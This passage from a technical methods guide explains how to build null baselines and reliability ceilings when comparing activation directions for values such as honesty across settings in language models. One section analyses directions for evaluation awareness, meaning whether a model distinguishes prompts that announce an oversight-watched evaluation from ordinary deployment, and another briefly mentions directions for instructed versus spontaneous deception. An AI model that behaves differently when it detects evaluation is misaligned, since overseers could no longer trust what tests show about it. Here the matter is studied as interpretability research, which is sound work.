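An ordinary shuffle breaks every link between the labels and the texts, including accidental ones. If honest replies are longer in both settings, the real directions share a length component that the shuffled directions lack, so the cosine similarity of the real directions can exceed the shuffled baseline because of length alone.

A restricted shuffle permutes labels only among texts that are similar in a confounding feature. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether image models place written words with related meanings close together. They kept the vectors fixed and shuffled the category labels only among words of similar length, because words in one category may also resemble each other in spelling or length. Each shuffled score therefore includes any advantage from similar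 length.

For honesty, a researcher would sort the texts of each setting into length bands or topics and shuffle the labels within those. Suppose 40 of the 50 honest replies are long and 40 of the 50 dishonest ones are short. In every restricted shuffle, the group labelled honest still contains 40 long replies and the other group 10, so the null directions keep the whole length effect. They also keep some of the honesty effect, because long replies are mostly honest. On average, the group labelled honest is 68% honest after the shuffle and the other group 32%, which leaves 36% of the value direction in the null. A restricted shuffle can therefore miss a real similarity, and this becomes more likely the more closely length follows honesty. If all the honest replies are long and all the dishonest ones short, shuffling within length bands changes no labels, and every draw gives the real cosine.

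Sign flips are a restricted shuffle that swaps labels only within each pair, so they hold constant whatever the two members share, such as topic. But if the honest member is always longer, the flips scramble the length difference along with the label, and the baseline doesn't control for length. Fixing this requires rewriting the texts to equal length, because no grouping of pairs can separate length from the label.

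## Baselines from other values and from size-matched random changes

Shuffling also breaks accidental links between labels and texts, so a cosine above the shuffled-label baseline shows only that two honesty directions have something in common. What they share could be honesty, bad news, compliance with the system prompt or better behaviour in general.

A baseline can rule out a rival explanation only if it keeps every feature the explanation depends on and removes only the value being studied. For example, honesty directions from different settings might look alike only because any two directions extracted with this kind of prompt do. To test this, the researcher needs to compare them with directions for other values, extracted in the same settings with the same kind of prompt.

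### Crossing values with settings

Psychologists worked out this design long before language models existed. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two tests can correlate because of either. Their matrix lists the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. With values in place of traits and settings in place of methods, it contains these comparisons:

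| Comparison | Example | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| same value, different settings | honesty in advice and in coding | a shared value, or anything common to all value directions |
| different values, same setting | honesty and courtesy, both in advice | the setting and its prompts, a real relation between the values, or anything common to all value directions |
| different values, different settings | honesty in advice and courtesy in coding | a real relation between the values, or anything common to all value directions |

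The last row is the baseline for the first. The evidence for a shared value is how much more honesty resembles itself across settings than it resembles other values across settings.

In one of Campbell and Fiske's own examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the measures did badly on this comparison. The study used ratings by classmates and a word-association test. Honesty correlated at 0.12 across the two methods, but rated honesty correlated at 0.14 with courtesy on the association test, and rated poise correlated at 0.16 with honesty on that test. Among the ratings alone, honesty and motivation at school correlated at 0.78, almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80). Campbell and Fiske also complained that full matrices were rare, and that researchers often reported a single trait measured by two methods. A single cosine between honesty in casual advice and honesty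 in coding is incomplete in the same way, because it includes no comparison with other values.

### Three values in two settings

Suppose a researcher extracts directions for honesty, courtesy and thrift, where thrift means saving the user's money in casual advice and computing time in coding. These are invented cosines:

| | Honesty, advice | Courtesy, advice | Thrift, advice | Honesty, coding | Courtesy, coding |
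|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, advice | 0.62 | | | | |
| Thrift, advice | 0.58 | 0.60 | | | |
| Honesty, coding | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.40 | | |
| Courtesy, coding | 0.41 | **0.52** | 0.42 | 0.66 | |
| Thrift, coding | 0.39 | 0.38 | **0.47** | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Each bold figure is the cosine between a value's directions in the two settings. For honesty it is 0.45. The four cosines between honesty in one setting and another value in the other setting are 0.41, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.40. Their mean, 0.40, is the baseline, and honesty exceeds it by 0.05. If the 0.40 comes from a component common to all the value directions, and the rest of each direction is orthogonal to that component, then the remainders of the two honesty directions have a cosine of only 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.08.

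A shuffled-label test wouldn't reveal this. The lowest cross-setting score in the table is 0.38, between courtesy in advice and thrift in coding. If chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.16, as in the earlier example, even that score is 2.4 standard deviations above zero, with a one-sided p of about 0.008. If a significant cosine were enough to show a shared value, courtesy and thrift would count as the same value.

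Honesty in advice also resembles courtesy in advice (0.62) more than it resembles honesty in coding. Campbell and Fiske wanted measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method, but they thought most measures of individual differences would fail this requirement. Failing it doesn't rule out a shared value, since a direction can contain a large part that depends on the setting and a smaller part that doesn't. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a modern restatement of the framework, that the second factor (here, the setting) often deserves study in its own right and shouldn't automatically count as error. The high within-setting scores may show that coding changes how the model represents all its values.

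Directions for different values may also be similar because they share a baseline. Researchers sometimes subtract the average representation of one set of neutral texts from the averages for honest, courteous and thrifty texts, so the noise in the neutral average enters every direction. If the groups are equally large and none of the values has any effect, two such directions still have a cosine of about 0.5. Using separate neutral texts for each value avoids this.

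Noise can distort the baseline in the opposite direction if the other values are harder to measure than honesty. Suppose every true cosine between settings is 0.45, so honesty isn't special. If the honesty directions are nearly free of noise but half the squared length of each thrift direction is noise, the measured cosine between honesty and thrift falls to 0.45 × √0.5 ≈ 0.32. The cosine between honesty directions stays near 0.45, so it appears to exceed its baseline by 0.13. Using equal numbers of texts helps, but the researcher still has to check how reproducible each direction is. Marsh and colleagues estimate measurement error first and then compare the corrected correlations.

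### Other values, same prompts

The choice of prompts can change a baseline greatly. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 claim that different language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. The original paper counted two answers as convergent if the cosine between their text embeddings was above 0.8. Text embeddings are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text. The paper's baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median cosine of about 0.11 and exceed 0.8 in only about one pair in 2,000.

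But answers to different prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and format as well as in their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. They separated the ideas in two ways:

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| different prompts | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
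| same prompt, different clusters of embeddings (50 prompts) | 0.723 | 32% |
| same prompt, different ideas according to a language model (15 prompts) | 0.703 | 20% |

Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.11 and the 0.8 threshold. Some convergence remains, because the original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. Even so, cosine similarity was mediocre at telling same-idea pairs from different-idea pairs, scoring 0.727 where guessing would score 0.5.

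The 0.72 isn't a baseline for value directions, because these figures describe embeddings of finished text from 43 models, not the activations of one model. Subtracting the dishonest group from the honest one should also remove much of what comes from the prompt. A study of values should still extract the courtesy and thrift directions from the same situations as the honesty direction. In casual advice, for example, all three could use the mechanic's note, with replies that vary in honesty, in courtesy, or in whether they recommend the cheaper repair.

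This matters most if the same items appear in both settings, since shared items can raise the cosine between unrelated directions. If honesty has one set of items, used in both settings, and courtesy has another, the two honesty directions share items but the honesty and courtesy directions don't. Any excess in the honesty-to-honesty score could then come entirely from the items. A fair table uses the same items for all values, or different items in every cell.

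The baseline also varies by prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. Averaging over many situations could hide that honesty exceeds its baseline in some and falls below it in others, so it's worth computing the table separately for a few groups of situations.

Comparing honesty with other values can't control for a surface feature that appears only in the honesty prompts. If the honest prompts in both settings contain the word "honest", and the courteous ones contain "polite", the word "honest" raises the bold score for honesty but doesn't change the baseline. Bad news has the same effect if it appears in the honest prompts but not in the courteous or thrifty ones. The table therefore can't replace careful matching within each contrast set.

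### Reassigning the values at random

A permutation test can show whether the bold scores are higher than expected if the value names meant nothing. The researcher keeps the directions fixed and randomly changes which coding direction is paired with which advice direction. The statistic is the average cosine over the pairs, and p is the share of all possible matchings that score at least as high as the correct one.

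The correct matching in the example averages (0.45 + 0.52 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.48. The five others average 0.40, 0.40, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. The correct matching has the highest average, but three values allow only six matchings, so p is 1/6 ≈ 0.17. This is the lowest p possible with three values, even if the scores were 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Adding texts doesn't lower this minimum, because the number of matchings depends only on the number of values.

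| Number of values | Possible matchings | Smallest p for all values together | Smallest p for honesty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | below 0.000001 | 0.10 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | practically zero | 0.05 |

The last column matters for a claim about honesty specifically. In the example, courtesy has the largest excess and contributes most to the average, so the result for all values together could be significant even if honesty failed the test completely. To test honesty alone, the researcher ranks its cross-setting score among the cosines between honesty in advice and every value in coding. With k values, the smallest possible p is 1/k, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 20 values. With 53 values, the number of traits Zeng and colleagues extracted, the minimum would be 0.019.

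With few values, a researcher can instead resample the text pairs with replacement, recompute the whole table each time, and record how far honesty exceeds its baseline. Marsh and colleagues run a comparable test on questionnaire data from 18,047 students, using standard errors for the difference between the average same-trait and different-trait correlations. An interval of 0.02 to 0.08 for the excess would show that honesty's directions from different contexts resemble each other more than they resemble those for courtesy and thrift, but not that other comparison values would give the same answer. Resampling also adds noise to the directions, which lowers the cosines, so the researcher should take the spread from the resamples but the estimate from the original data.

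Both tests become misleading if the researcher picks the comparison values after seeing the scores. For example, dropping the value most similar to honesty would lower the baseline.

### When two values really are related

Suppose the baseline uses candour, the habit of volunteering relevant facts, instead of thrift, and honesty in one setting has a cosine of 0.44 with candour in the other. Honesty's cosine with itself across the two settings exceeds this baseline by only 0.01. But candour and honesty are related, so a model that represented honesty identically in both settings might still produce that baseline. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about a study of hunger, thirst and sex drives in animals. Correlations between different drives measured by different methods were high, which could have meant that the methods overlapped or that the drives did.

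The researcher can test which explanation is right by crossing the two values, so that the honest and dishonest groups contain equal numbers of candid and reticent replies. An honest, reticent reply says only that the gearbox is failing, while a dishonest, candid one says the gearbox is sound but adds, without being asked, that the tyres are worn. If the cosine between honesty and candour drops, the original contrast sets had mixed the two values. If it stays high, the similarity comes from the model or from the prompts.

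The pattern across the table also helps, because a common artefact should raise every cell, whereas a relation between honesty and candour should raise only the cells for that pair, in both settings. Marsh and colleagues describe an index for this, calculated by listing the correlations between different traits within each method and then correlating the two lists. For the honesty, courtesy and thrift table, the lists are (0.62, 0.58, 0.60) and (0.66, 0.64, 0.62), and the index is 0.5. An index based on lists of three means little, but ten values would give lists of 45. Even a high index doesn't prove that the values are related, since the prompts for honesty and candour may share vocabulary in both settings.

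A high score within one setting is especially weak evidence that two values are related. In interviews from one study that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, attitudes towards one's father correlated at 0.64 with attitudes towards one's boss, but also at 0.65 with attitudes towards one's peers. The father-boss correlation is therefore weak evidence of a general attitude towards authority, and it was only 0.08 and 0.19 when the two attitudes were measured by different methods.

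If the cosine between settings is 0.45 for honesty with honesty and 0.44 for honesty with candour, and the relation to candour holds up, the model would seem to share something broader than honesty, such as openness with the facts. It might also share a component common to all desirable behaviour. Someone studying honesty would want to exclude that component, but it would be worth measuring in a study of whether the model tries to be good in both settings. Adding a few neutral traits, such as formality or a preference for short sentences, shows whether desirability explains the baseline. If honesty has a cosine of 0.40 with courtesy across settings but only 0.10 with formality, desirability probably explains much of the baseline.

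Opposed values cause the reverse problem. If courtesy makes a reply less blunt and honesty makes it more blunt, their opposition can offset the effect on the cosine of the component that all the directions share. The cosine between the courtesy and honesty directions could be near zero even though the shared component makes up 40% of each direction's squared length, and honesty's 0.45 would then look specific to honesty. So it's better to report every cell than only the average of the different-value cells.

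### Keeping the size and randomising the direction

Two changes can also look alike because they are large in the same places. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, encountered this problem when comparing different models. For each model, he found the directions in which its next-token probabilities respond most strongly and expressed each as changes to the probabilities of words in a shared vocabulary. He then measured how much the subspaces spanned by the top six directions overlapped between model families.

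| Comparison | What it preserves | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| real subspaces | everything | 0.698 |
| shuffled words | neither the size nor the direction of each word's change | 0.025 |
| size-matched | the size of each word's change | 0.636 |

Nearly all the overlap looks like shared structure when compared with the shuffled words. Against the size-matched null, only about 9% of it is left, an excess of 0.063 with a 95% interval that runs from 0.056 to 0.070. The sizes of the changes can produce overlap on their own. For example, if all the change in both models fell on the same six words, any two six-dimensional subspaces would coincide, no matter how each model moved those words.

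The 9% may understate what the models share. The size-matched null scores 0.636, so if identical subspaces score 1, the models could exceed the null by at most 0.364, and their excess of 0.063 is 17% of that. This excess also seems to reflect something about training, since it was larger within model families (0.088) than between them (0.064). The models share the other 91% too, but Picozzi attributes it to their similar output probabilities, which one can establish without comparing directions.

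Picozzi compares the outputs of different models, so neither 0.636 nor 9% is an estimate for one model's values in two settings. The construction carries over, though. Since cosine ignores length, the sizes have to match at a finer level than the whole vector, for instance by keeping the absolute size of every coordinate in both directions and giving each coordinate a random sign. Unlike the sign flips for matched pairs, this operates on the finished directions and needs no labels. For directions scaled to length 1, the null cosines have

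```
average of cos(u, w)    = 0
average of cos(u, w)²   = Σ uᵢ² wᵢ²
```

Suppose the directions have 4,096 coordinates, and the same coordinate holds half the squared length of each. If its sign matches in both directions and the other coordinates contribute nothing on balance, the real cosine is 0.50. Randomly reordering the coordinates gives null cosines with a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.50 would be 32 standard deviations above zero. If the sizes stay in place and only the signs are randomized, the null cosines cluster around 0.5 and −0.5, and about a quarter of them are at least as high as the real one. The real cosine comes from one large coordinate having the same sign in both directions, which would happen by chance half the time.

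The null cosines average zero, so subtracting their average, as Picozzi does with overlaps, would leave the real cosine unchanged. The researcher should instead compare the real cosine with the whole null distribution, or square the cosines before subtracting. In the example, the real squared cosine and the average null squared cosine are both 0.25, so the difference is zero.

If the dominant direction combines many coordinates, matching sizes coordinate by coordinate misses it, because no single coordinate looks unusual. Matching sizes along the principal components of the pair differences catches this case. Either version can be too strict, since the model may represent honesty partly through which components it uses, and the null counts that as an artefact.

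Comparing honesty with several other values often makes the size-matched null unnecessary. If the directions for courtesy and thrift also have large components along the dominant coordinate, with the same sign, their cosines with honesty will be near 0.5 too, so the baseline will already include that coordinate's effect. The size-matched null is more useful to someone who has only one published pair of honesty directions and no other values for comparison.

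## How high the similarity could be: repeat measurements and alternative wordings

Null baselines give the cosine to expect when two directions have nothing relevant in common. The highest cosine to expect is below 1, because two measurements of the same value in the same setting will differ if they use different sample texts or different wording. A cosine of 0.4 between honesty in casual advice and honesty in coding could therefore mean that the model has two representations with something in common, or that it has one representation that was measured badly.

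*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how far noise alone can lower the cosine. The researchers had language models write stories about 1,036 concepts and their opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness, and computed a direction for each concept as a difference of means in three models of 8–9 billion parameters. Two directions for the same concept, computed from separate sets of eight stories per side, had a typical cosine of 0.39–0.47, depending on the model. The cosine rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories per side and to 0.994–0.995 between halves of the full 1,000.

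The earlier formula S / (S + N) accounts for the first step. A cosine of 0.43 with eight stories means that N is 1.33 times S. Using 16 times as many stories cuts N to 0.083 times S, which gives 0.92. (For the halves of the full set the formula predicts 0.98, a little too low.)

Directions this noisy can still classify well. With eight stories per side, they separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Good classification therefore doesn't show that a direction is precise enough to compare with another.

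Scherbakov and colleagues found that the direction for "truthfulness vs lying" was among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. Directions also converged more slowly when the two sides of a contrast used similar words. Careful matching makes the words more similar, so it will probably require more texts.

### Split halves and the correction for noise

The standard way to measure this noise is to split the data:

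1. In each setting, divide the items at random into two halves. Keep a pair, its mirror image and its paraphrases in the same half.
2. Compute a direction from each half, and the cosine r between the two directions.
3. Repeat with many random divisions and average r.
4. Convert r into the reliability of a direction computed from all the items, R = 2r / (1 + r).
5. Divide the cross-setting cosine c by √(R_A · R_B), where A and B are the settings.

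Step 4 uses the Spearman–Brown formula because a half-sample has twice the noise variance of the full sample. This means r is S / (S + 2N), which the formula converts to S / (S + N).

The square root in step 5 comes from the fact that a noisy direction and the true one have a cosine of √R, whereas two equally noisy directions have a cosine of R. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes the same rule from the theory of psychological tests, and uses it to estimate the highest correlation that a model's predictions could have with people's ratings. With ρ for the true cosine between the two value directions,

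```
c ≈ ρ · √(R_A · R_B)
```

The square root on the right is the ceiling, the cosine that an identical value would get. The same observed cosine of 0.40 can lead to opposite conclusions:

| Data | Half-sample cosines (advice, coding) | Reliabilities | Ceiling | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| precise | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

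The correction multiplies the score, so it can't raise a score near zero by much. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) relies on this when it compares, question by question, how irrelevant text in the prompt affects different models' answers. The correlations between models were close to zero. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the reliabilities were at least 0.75, so noise could have reduced any true correlation by at most a quarter.

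The corrected cosine also needs an interval. Sikora and colleagues resample the items, convert each cosine with arctanh, and convert back at the end, which keeps the interval below 1. They centre the interval on the observed cosine instead of the average of the resampled cosines, which is lower. But noise in the original sample also lowers the observed cosine, so both ends of the interval still have to be divided by the ceiling.

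### When the correction misleads

If the reliabilities are low, the correction magnifies every error. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the ceiling is 0.24. Dividing by it turns an observed cosine of 0.30 into 1.22, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1, and turns an error of 0.05 into 0.2. It is then better to collect more texts than to apply the correction.

The formula also fails when both settings use the same items, because the shared content raises the cross-setting cosine but not the split-half cosines, whose halves contain different items. To avoid this, one can compare the direction from one half of the items in advice with the direction from the other half in coding, then divide by √(r_A · r_B), omitting step 4. Every cosine then compares two half-samples with no items in common.

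The correction removes only the effect of noise. If a shared surface feature, such as bad news, gives two unrelated values a cosine of 0.5 and noise lowers it to 0.4, the correction raises it back to 0.5.

The most serious problem is that the two halves usually share the same prompt wording. If one system prompt produces all the honest replies, it affects both halves equally and raises their similarity, just as honesty does. Comparing split halves therefore shows how much the result would vary with other items, but not with another prompt.

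### Thirty-six framings around the same text

In a study of evaluation awareness, Noël measured the effect of wording by changing only the wording. The study's directions come from the difference between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, or deployment. Noël wrote six framings of each kind. One evaluation framing describes a trial watched by an oversight team. The deployment framings include a private everyday chat, a service answering requests from an app, and an agent halfway through a job. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs, all with the same task text.

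Noël computed all 36 directions in ten instruction-tuned models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters:

| Directions compared | Cosine, averaged over prompt tokens | Cosine, last token |
|---|---|---|
| one framing pair, separate halves of the items | 0.9995 | 0.9835 |
| two different framing pairs | 0.3749 | 0.3520 |

By the split-half test these directions are almost perfectly measured. Changing the wording nevertheless turns them by about 68 degrees.

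Noël also divided the variance of the directions into a part common to all the framing pairs (27.3%), a part specific to the evaluation framing (39.9%) and a part specific to the deployment framing (31.5%). If the directions have similar lengths, the cosine between two of them should be about the sum of the shares they have in common. That gives 0.27 for two pairs with no framing in common, 0.67 for two with the same evaluation framing and 0.59 for two with the same deployment framing. Each of the 36 pairs has no framing in common with 25 of the others, the same evaluation framing as five and the same deployment framing as five. The weighted average is 0.375, which matches the table. Reusing one system prompt in two measurements can therefore add 0.3 or 0.4 to their cosine.

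The choice of framing also affected published conclusions. Researchers score such directions by how far their AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer, and ask whether larger models score higher. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and log model size was positive for 21 framing pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Three pairs with the same evaluation framing had correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

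The scores are weak evidence of a direction's quality. The test set consists of 400 prompts, which are either artificial multiple-choice questions or real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993, and much of that separation came from words such as "choice" and "write". Noël then applied random sign flips to the 204 question pairs behind another researcher's published directions. These content-free directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores. Noël attributes this to the many differences between the two kinds of prompt, which allow an arbitrary direction to partly separate them. Taking the best layer then raises the score further.

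### Why more framings help where more items don't

Noël analyses the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on choices the examiner makes. For example, a pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the grader. A grader who lowers every mark equally doesn't affect the pupils' ranking, but one who favours some pupils does, and having the same grader mark more questions won't remove that bias.

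Here the models take the place of the pupils and the framings that of the graders. With k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

```
                              V_model
───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
V_model + V_model×framing / k + V_model×item / n + V_residual / (k·n)
```

V_model is the variance of the models' true scores. V_model×framing measures how much the ranking of the models changes from one framing to another, V_model×item measures the same change across items, and V_residual is the remaining variance. In the four Qwen2.5 models, V_model×framing was 13.4 times V_model×item.

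With one framing and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the framing term does not shrink as n grows. A limit of 0.021 means that the framing term is about 47 times V_model. Adding framings without limit, with the study's own number of item blocks, would raise the reliability to 0.541. Noël estimates that reaching a conventional reliability of 0.80 would take about nine framings, even if the models really differ as much as their published scores do.

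The same reasoning applies to the directions. If 27.3% of a direction's squared length is common to all framings, the rest belongs to the framing pair, and items are plentiful, then two averages over k separate framing pairs have a cosine of

```
0.273 / (0.273 + 0.727 / k)
```

This gives 0.53 for three pairs, 0.69 for six and 0.80 for eleven. Crossing six framings with six others produces 36 directions, but their average is hardly better than the average of six separate pairs because it still uses only 12 wordings.

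None of these figures is an estimate for honesty. Noël's paper is a single-author preprint about evaluation awareness, mostly in small open models, and its variance figures for the scores come from only four of them. When Noël repeated the analysis on two more model families, framings again mattered more than items, but the sizes changed a lot, with reliability ranging from 0.012 to 0.263. Noël also chose the six framings on each side, and a more uniform set would have given higher cosines.

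### Which changes of wording matter

Scherbakov and colleagues changed the wording too, and their directions hardly moved. They presented the same stories in five formats, for example as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply. In Qwen3-8B the average cosine between formats was 0.92–0.97. They also compared a direction from one group of stories with a direction from all the other groups:

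| Group held out | Cosine with the other groups | AUROC on the held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| one of five languages | 0.95–0.96 | 0.997–0.999 |
| one of ten genres | 0.91–0.92 | 0.999–1.000 |
| one of two story-writing models | 0.87 | 0.993–0.998 |

Some of the gap for genres is probably noise, since each genre supplies only 100 stories per side. The gap for the writing model is probably real, because both directions come from 500 stories per side and should agree almost perfectly if the writing model has no effect.

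Scherbakov and colleagues' results probably differ from Noël's because the changed words play a different role. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, both sides of the contrast share the same format, so its effect largely cancels in the subtraction. In Noël's, the framing creates the contrast, so the effect of its wording remains in the direction. An honesty study that uses a system prompt to produce lies resembles Noël's design, while one that uses matched replies to a mechanic's note is closer to Scherbakov and colleagues'.

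Directions for values and personality traits, like those for evaluation awareness, can be precise within one wording and still differ between wordings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* extracted directions for 36 behaviours and personality traits from Llama 2-7B-Chat with seven prompt types, some of which add an instruction or worked examples that bring out the behaviour. For the same behaviour, directions from different prompt types had average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The prompt types that leave the answer out had cosines of only 0.32–0.44 with one another. But when these prompt types included an instruction, ten pairs were usually enough to give a direction with a cosine of at least 0.95 to the one from the full data.

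### Comparing settings with wordings

A cosine between settings therefore has to be compared with the cosine between wordings inside one setting. The researcher writes several framings for casual advice and several for coding, computes a direction for each, and averages the cosines within advice (W_A), within coding (W_B) and between the two settings (c). The correction for noise then works for wording as well:

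```
corrected cosine = c / √(W_A · W_B)
```

Suppose c is 0.36 and both settings have split-half reliabilities of 0.98. Correcting for items alone gives 0.37, which looks like two largely separate values. But if different wordings have a cosine of 0.45 within advice and 0.40 within coding, the ceiling is 0.42 and the corrected cosine is 0.85. Rewording a prompt within one setting would then produce most of the apparent difference between the settings.

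The cross-setting pairs should share a framing only if the within-setting pairs do too. Otherwise, the shared words will raise c but not the ceiling. Six near-copies of one prompt give a ceiling near 1 and make every setting look different, while six wildly different prompts give a ceiling so low that no setting looks different. One way to get ordinary variation is to have several people write the framings independently.

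The representations being compared must all come from the same layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions for one behaviour built from different cues and datasets, each taken at its own best layer. Among the directions from different datasets, three have pairwise cosines of 0.72–0.91. The remaining one comes from layer 3 and aligns with none of them, which could be due to the difference in layer just as easily as the difference in dataset.

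### Testing whether two directions are equal

The opposite of the shuffled-label test is the one that Sikora and colleagues ran on word vectors to check whether two directions differ. For pairs of texts, it works as follows:

1. Compute the honest-minus-dishonest difference for every pair in both settings, and the cosine between the two average differences.
2. Put all the differences into one pool.
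3. Deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the cosine between the group averages.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and compute p as for shuffled labels, but count the random cosines at or below the observed one.

The test reassigns only the setting labels and keeps the honesty labels fixed. In the toy data, with pairs in the order listed, the observed cosine is 0.44. The other two ways to divide the four differences into two groups of two both give 0.53. The observed value is the lowest of the three, so p is 1/3.

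The random cosines centre on the reliability of the pooled data instead of on 1, so the test already allows for noise. But it still assumes that if the directions are equal, the settings are interchangeable, and a difference in topic is enough to break that assumption.

The value may also be stronger in one setting. Suppose honesty has the same direction in both settings, but the difference is twice as long in coding and the noise is equal. Noise rotates the weaker direction more than the medium-length averages in the random groups. By a rough calculation, with an effective dimension of 40, the test would wrongly reject equality about half the time, and adding items wouldn't help. Dividing each setting's differences by the length of that setting's direction removes most of this bias.

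Wording causes the most trouble here too. If each setting has a single framing, an item-level test will almost certainly reject equality, just as it would for two of Noël's framing pairs around identical text. The researcher should then shuffle whole framings, moving all the items of one framing together. The number of framings limits the p-value:

| Framings per setting | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p |
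|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

### Reading the two comparisons together

The null baselines and the repeat measurements can agree or disagree, which gives four outcomes:

| Above the null baselines | Below the repeat measurements | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | unrelated, as far as the study can detect |
| yes | yes | partly shared |
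| yes | no | indistinguishable |
| no | no | too imprecise to say |

A finding of "unrelated" supports only the claim that the two directions have no detectable component in common at the chosen layer and token position. That claim requires a high ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.3, a shared value and no shared value would produce much the same similarity, so the result belongs in the last row.

"Partly shared" is probably the most common outcome for well-measured directions. The researcher can then claim both a common component and a difference, and should report the corrected cosine with its interval. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) give an example from diabetes screening in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. Their prompts stated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, or the reverse. For each side, they measured how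 the activations shifted when the stated ratio grew from 2 to 20. In the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two shifts stayed close to its ceiling. In later layers it fell to around 0.8, so those layers have a large shared part and a part specific to each side. The ceiling might be lower if it were measured across alternative wordings, because the models' answers depended heavily on how the prompt phrased the costs. The answers moved in the right direction on both sides in only two of 12 combinations of model and phrasing.

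A test with few items or few framings can fail to reject equality even when the representations differ, so an "indistinguishable" result doesn't show that they are identical. To claim sameness, a researcher should state in advance the corrected cosine below which a difference would matter, for example 0.9, and show that the whole confidence interval lies above it.

Without directions from reworded prompts within each setting, we can't tell whether Luikham's cosine of 0.519 between instructed and spontaneous deception belongs in the second or third row.

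### Different directions with the same effect

Even when a low cosine passes all these checks, the two directions may have the same effect on what the model does. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of three coordinates. The directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, but adding either one to the residual stream changes the model's output in the same way.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by about Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If J turns some vector v₀ into zero, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this effect unchanged. Steering experiments therefore can't single out one of these directions as the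 model's own, which is what "non-identifiable" means.

The mathematics shows that such directions can exist, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker evidence that they are common. For five traits in two models, they steered once with the difference of means and once with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores could also be this close if neither direction changed them much.

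They also added to each steering vector a random perpendicular vector of the same length, which moved the output scores 54–105% as far as the steering vector had. A vector that J turns into zero wouldn't have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still. However, replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding the perpendicular one. Based on length alone, adding would move the scores 0.71 times as far as replacing. The ratio was 0.67–0.73 in Qwen, close to that prediction, and 0.47–0.68 in Llama, which gives the argument some support.

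*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4–0.6, and some were near zero, yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), two refusal directions both tended to raise the refusal rate, but in a matched example, the part specific to one made the model cite a lack of knowledge, while the part specific to the other made it cite safety.

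Whether two directions have the same effect depends on how finely the researcher measures behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, directions from the seven prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with many correlations above 0.8. On individual questions they agreed much less, and for some prompt types the correlation was negative.

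## Permutation baselines for scores that compare whole sets of activations

A value direction reduces each setting to one vector. Researchers can instead keep every item's activation and test whether the items relate to one another in the same way in both settings. Scores that make this comparison need the same items in both settings. They also need a different shuffle, which breaks the match between each item's two activations and leaves the value labels unchanged.

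### Three scores and a four-item example

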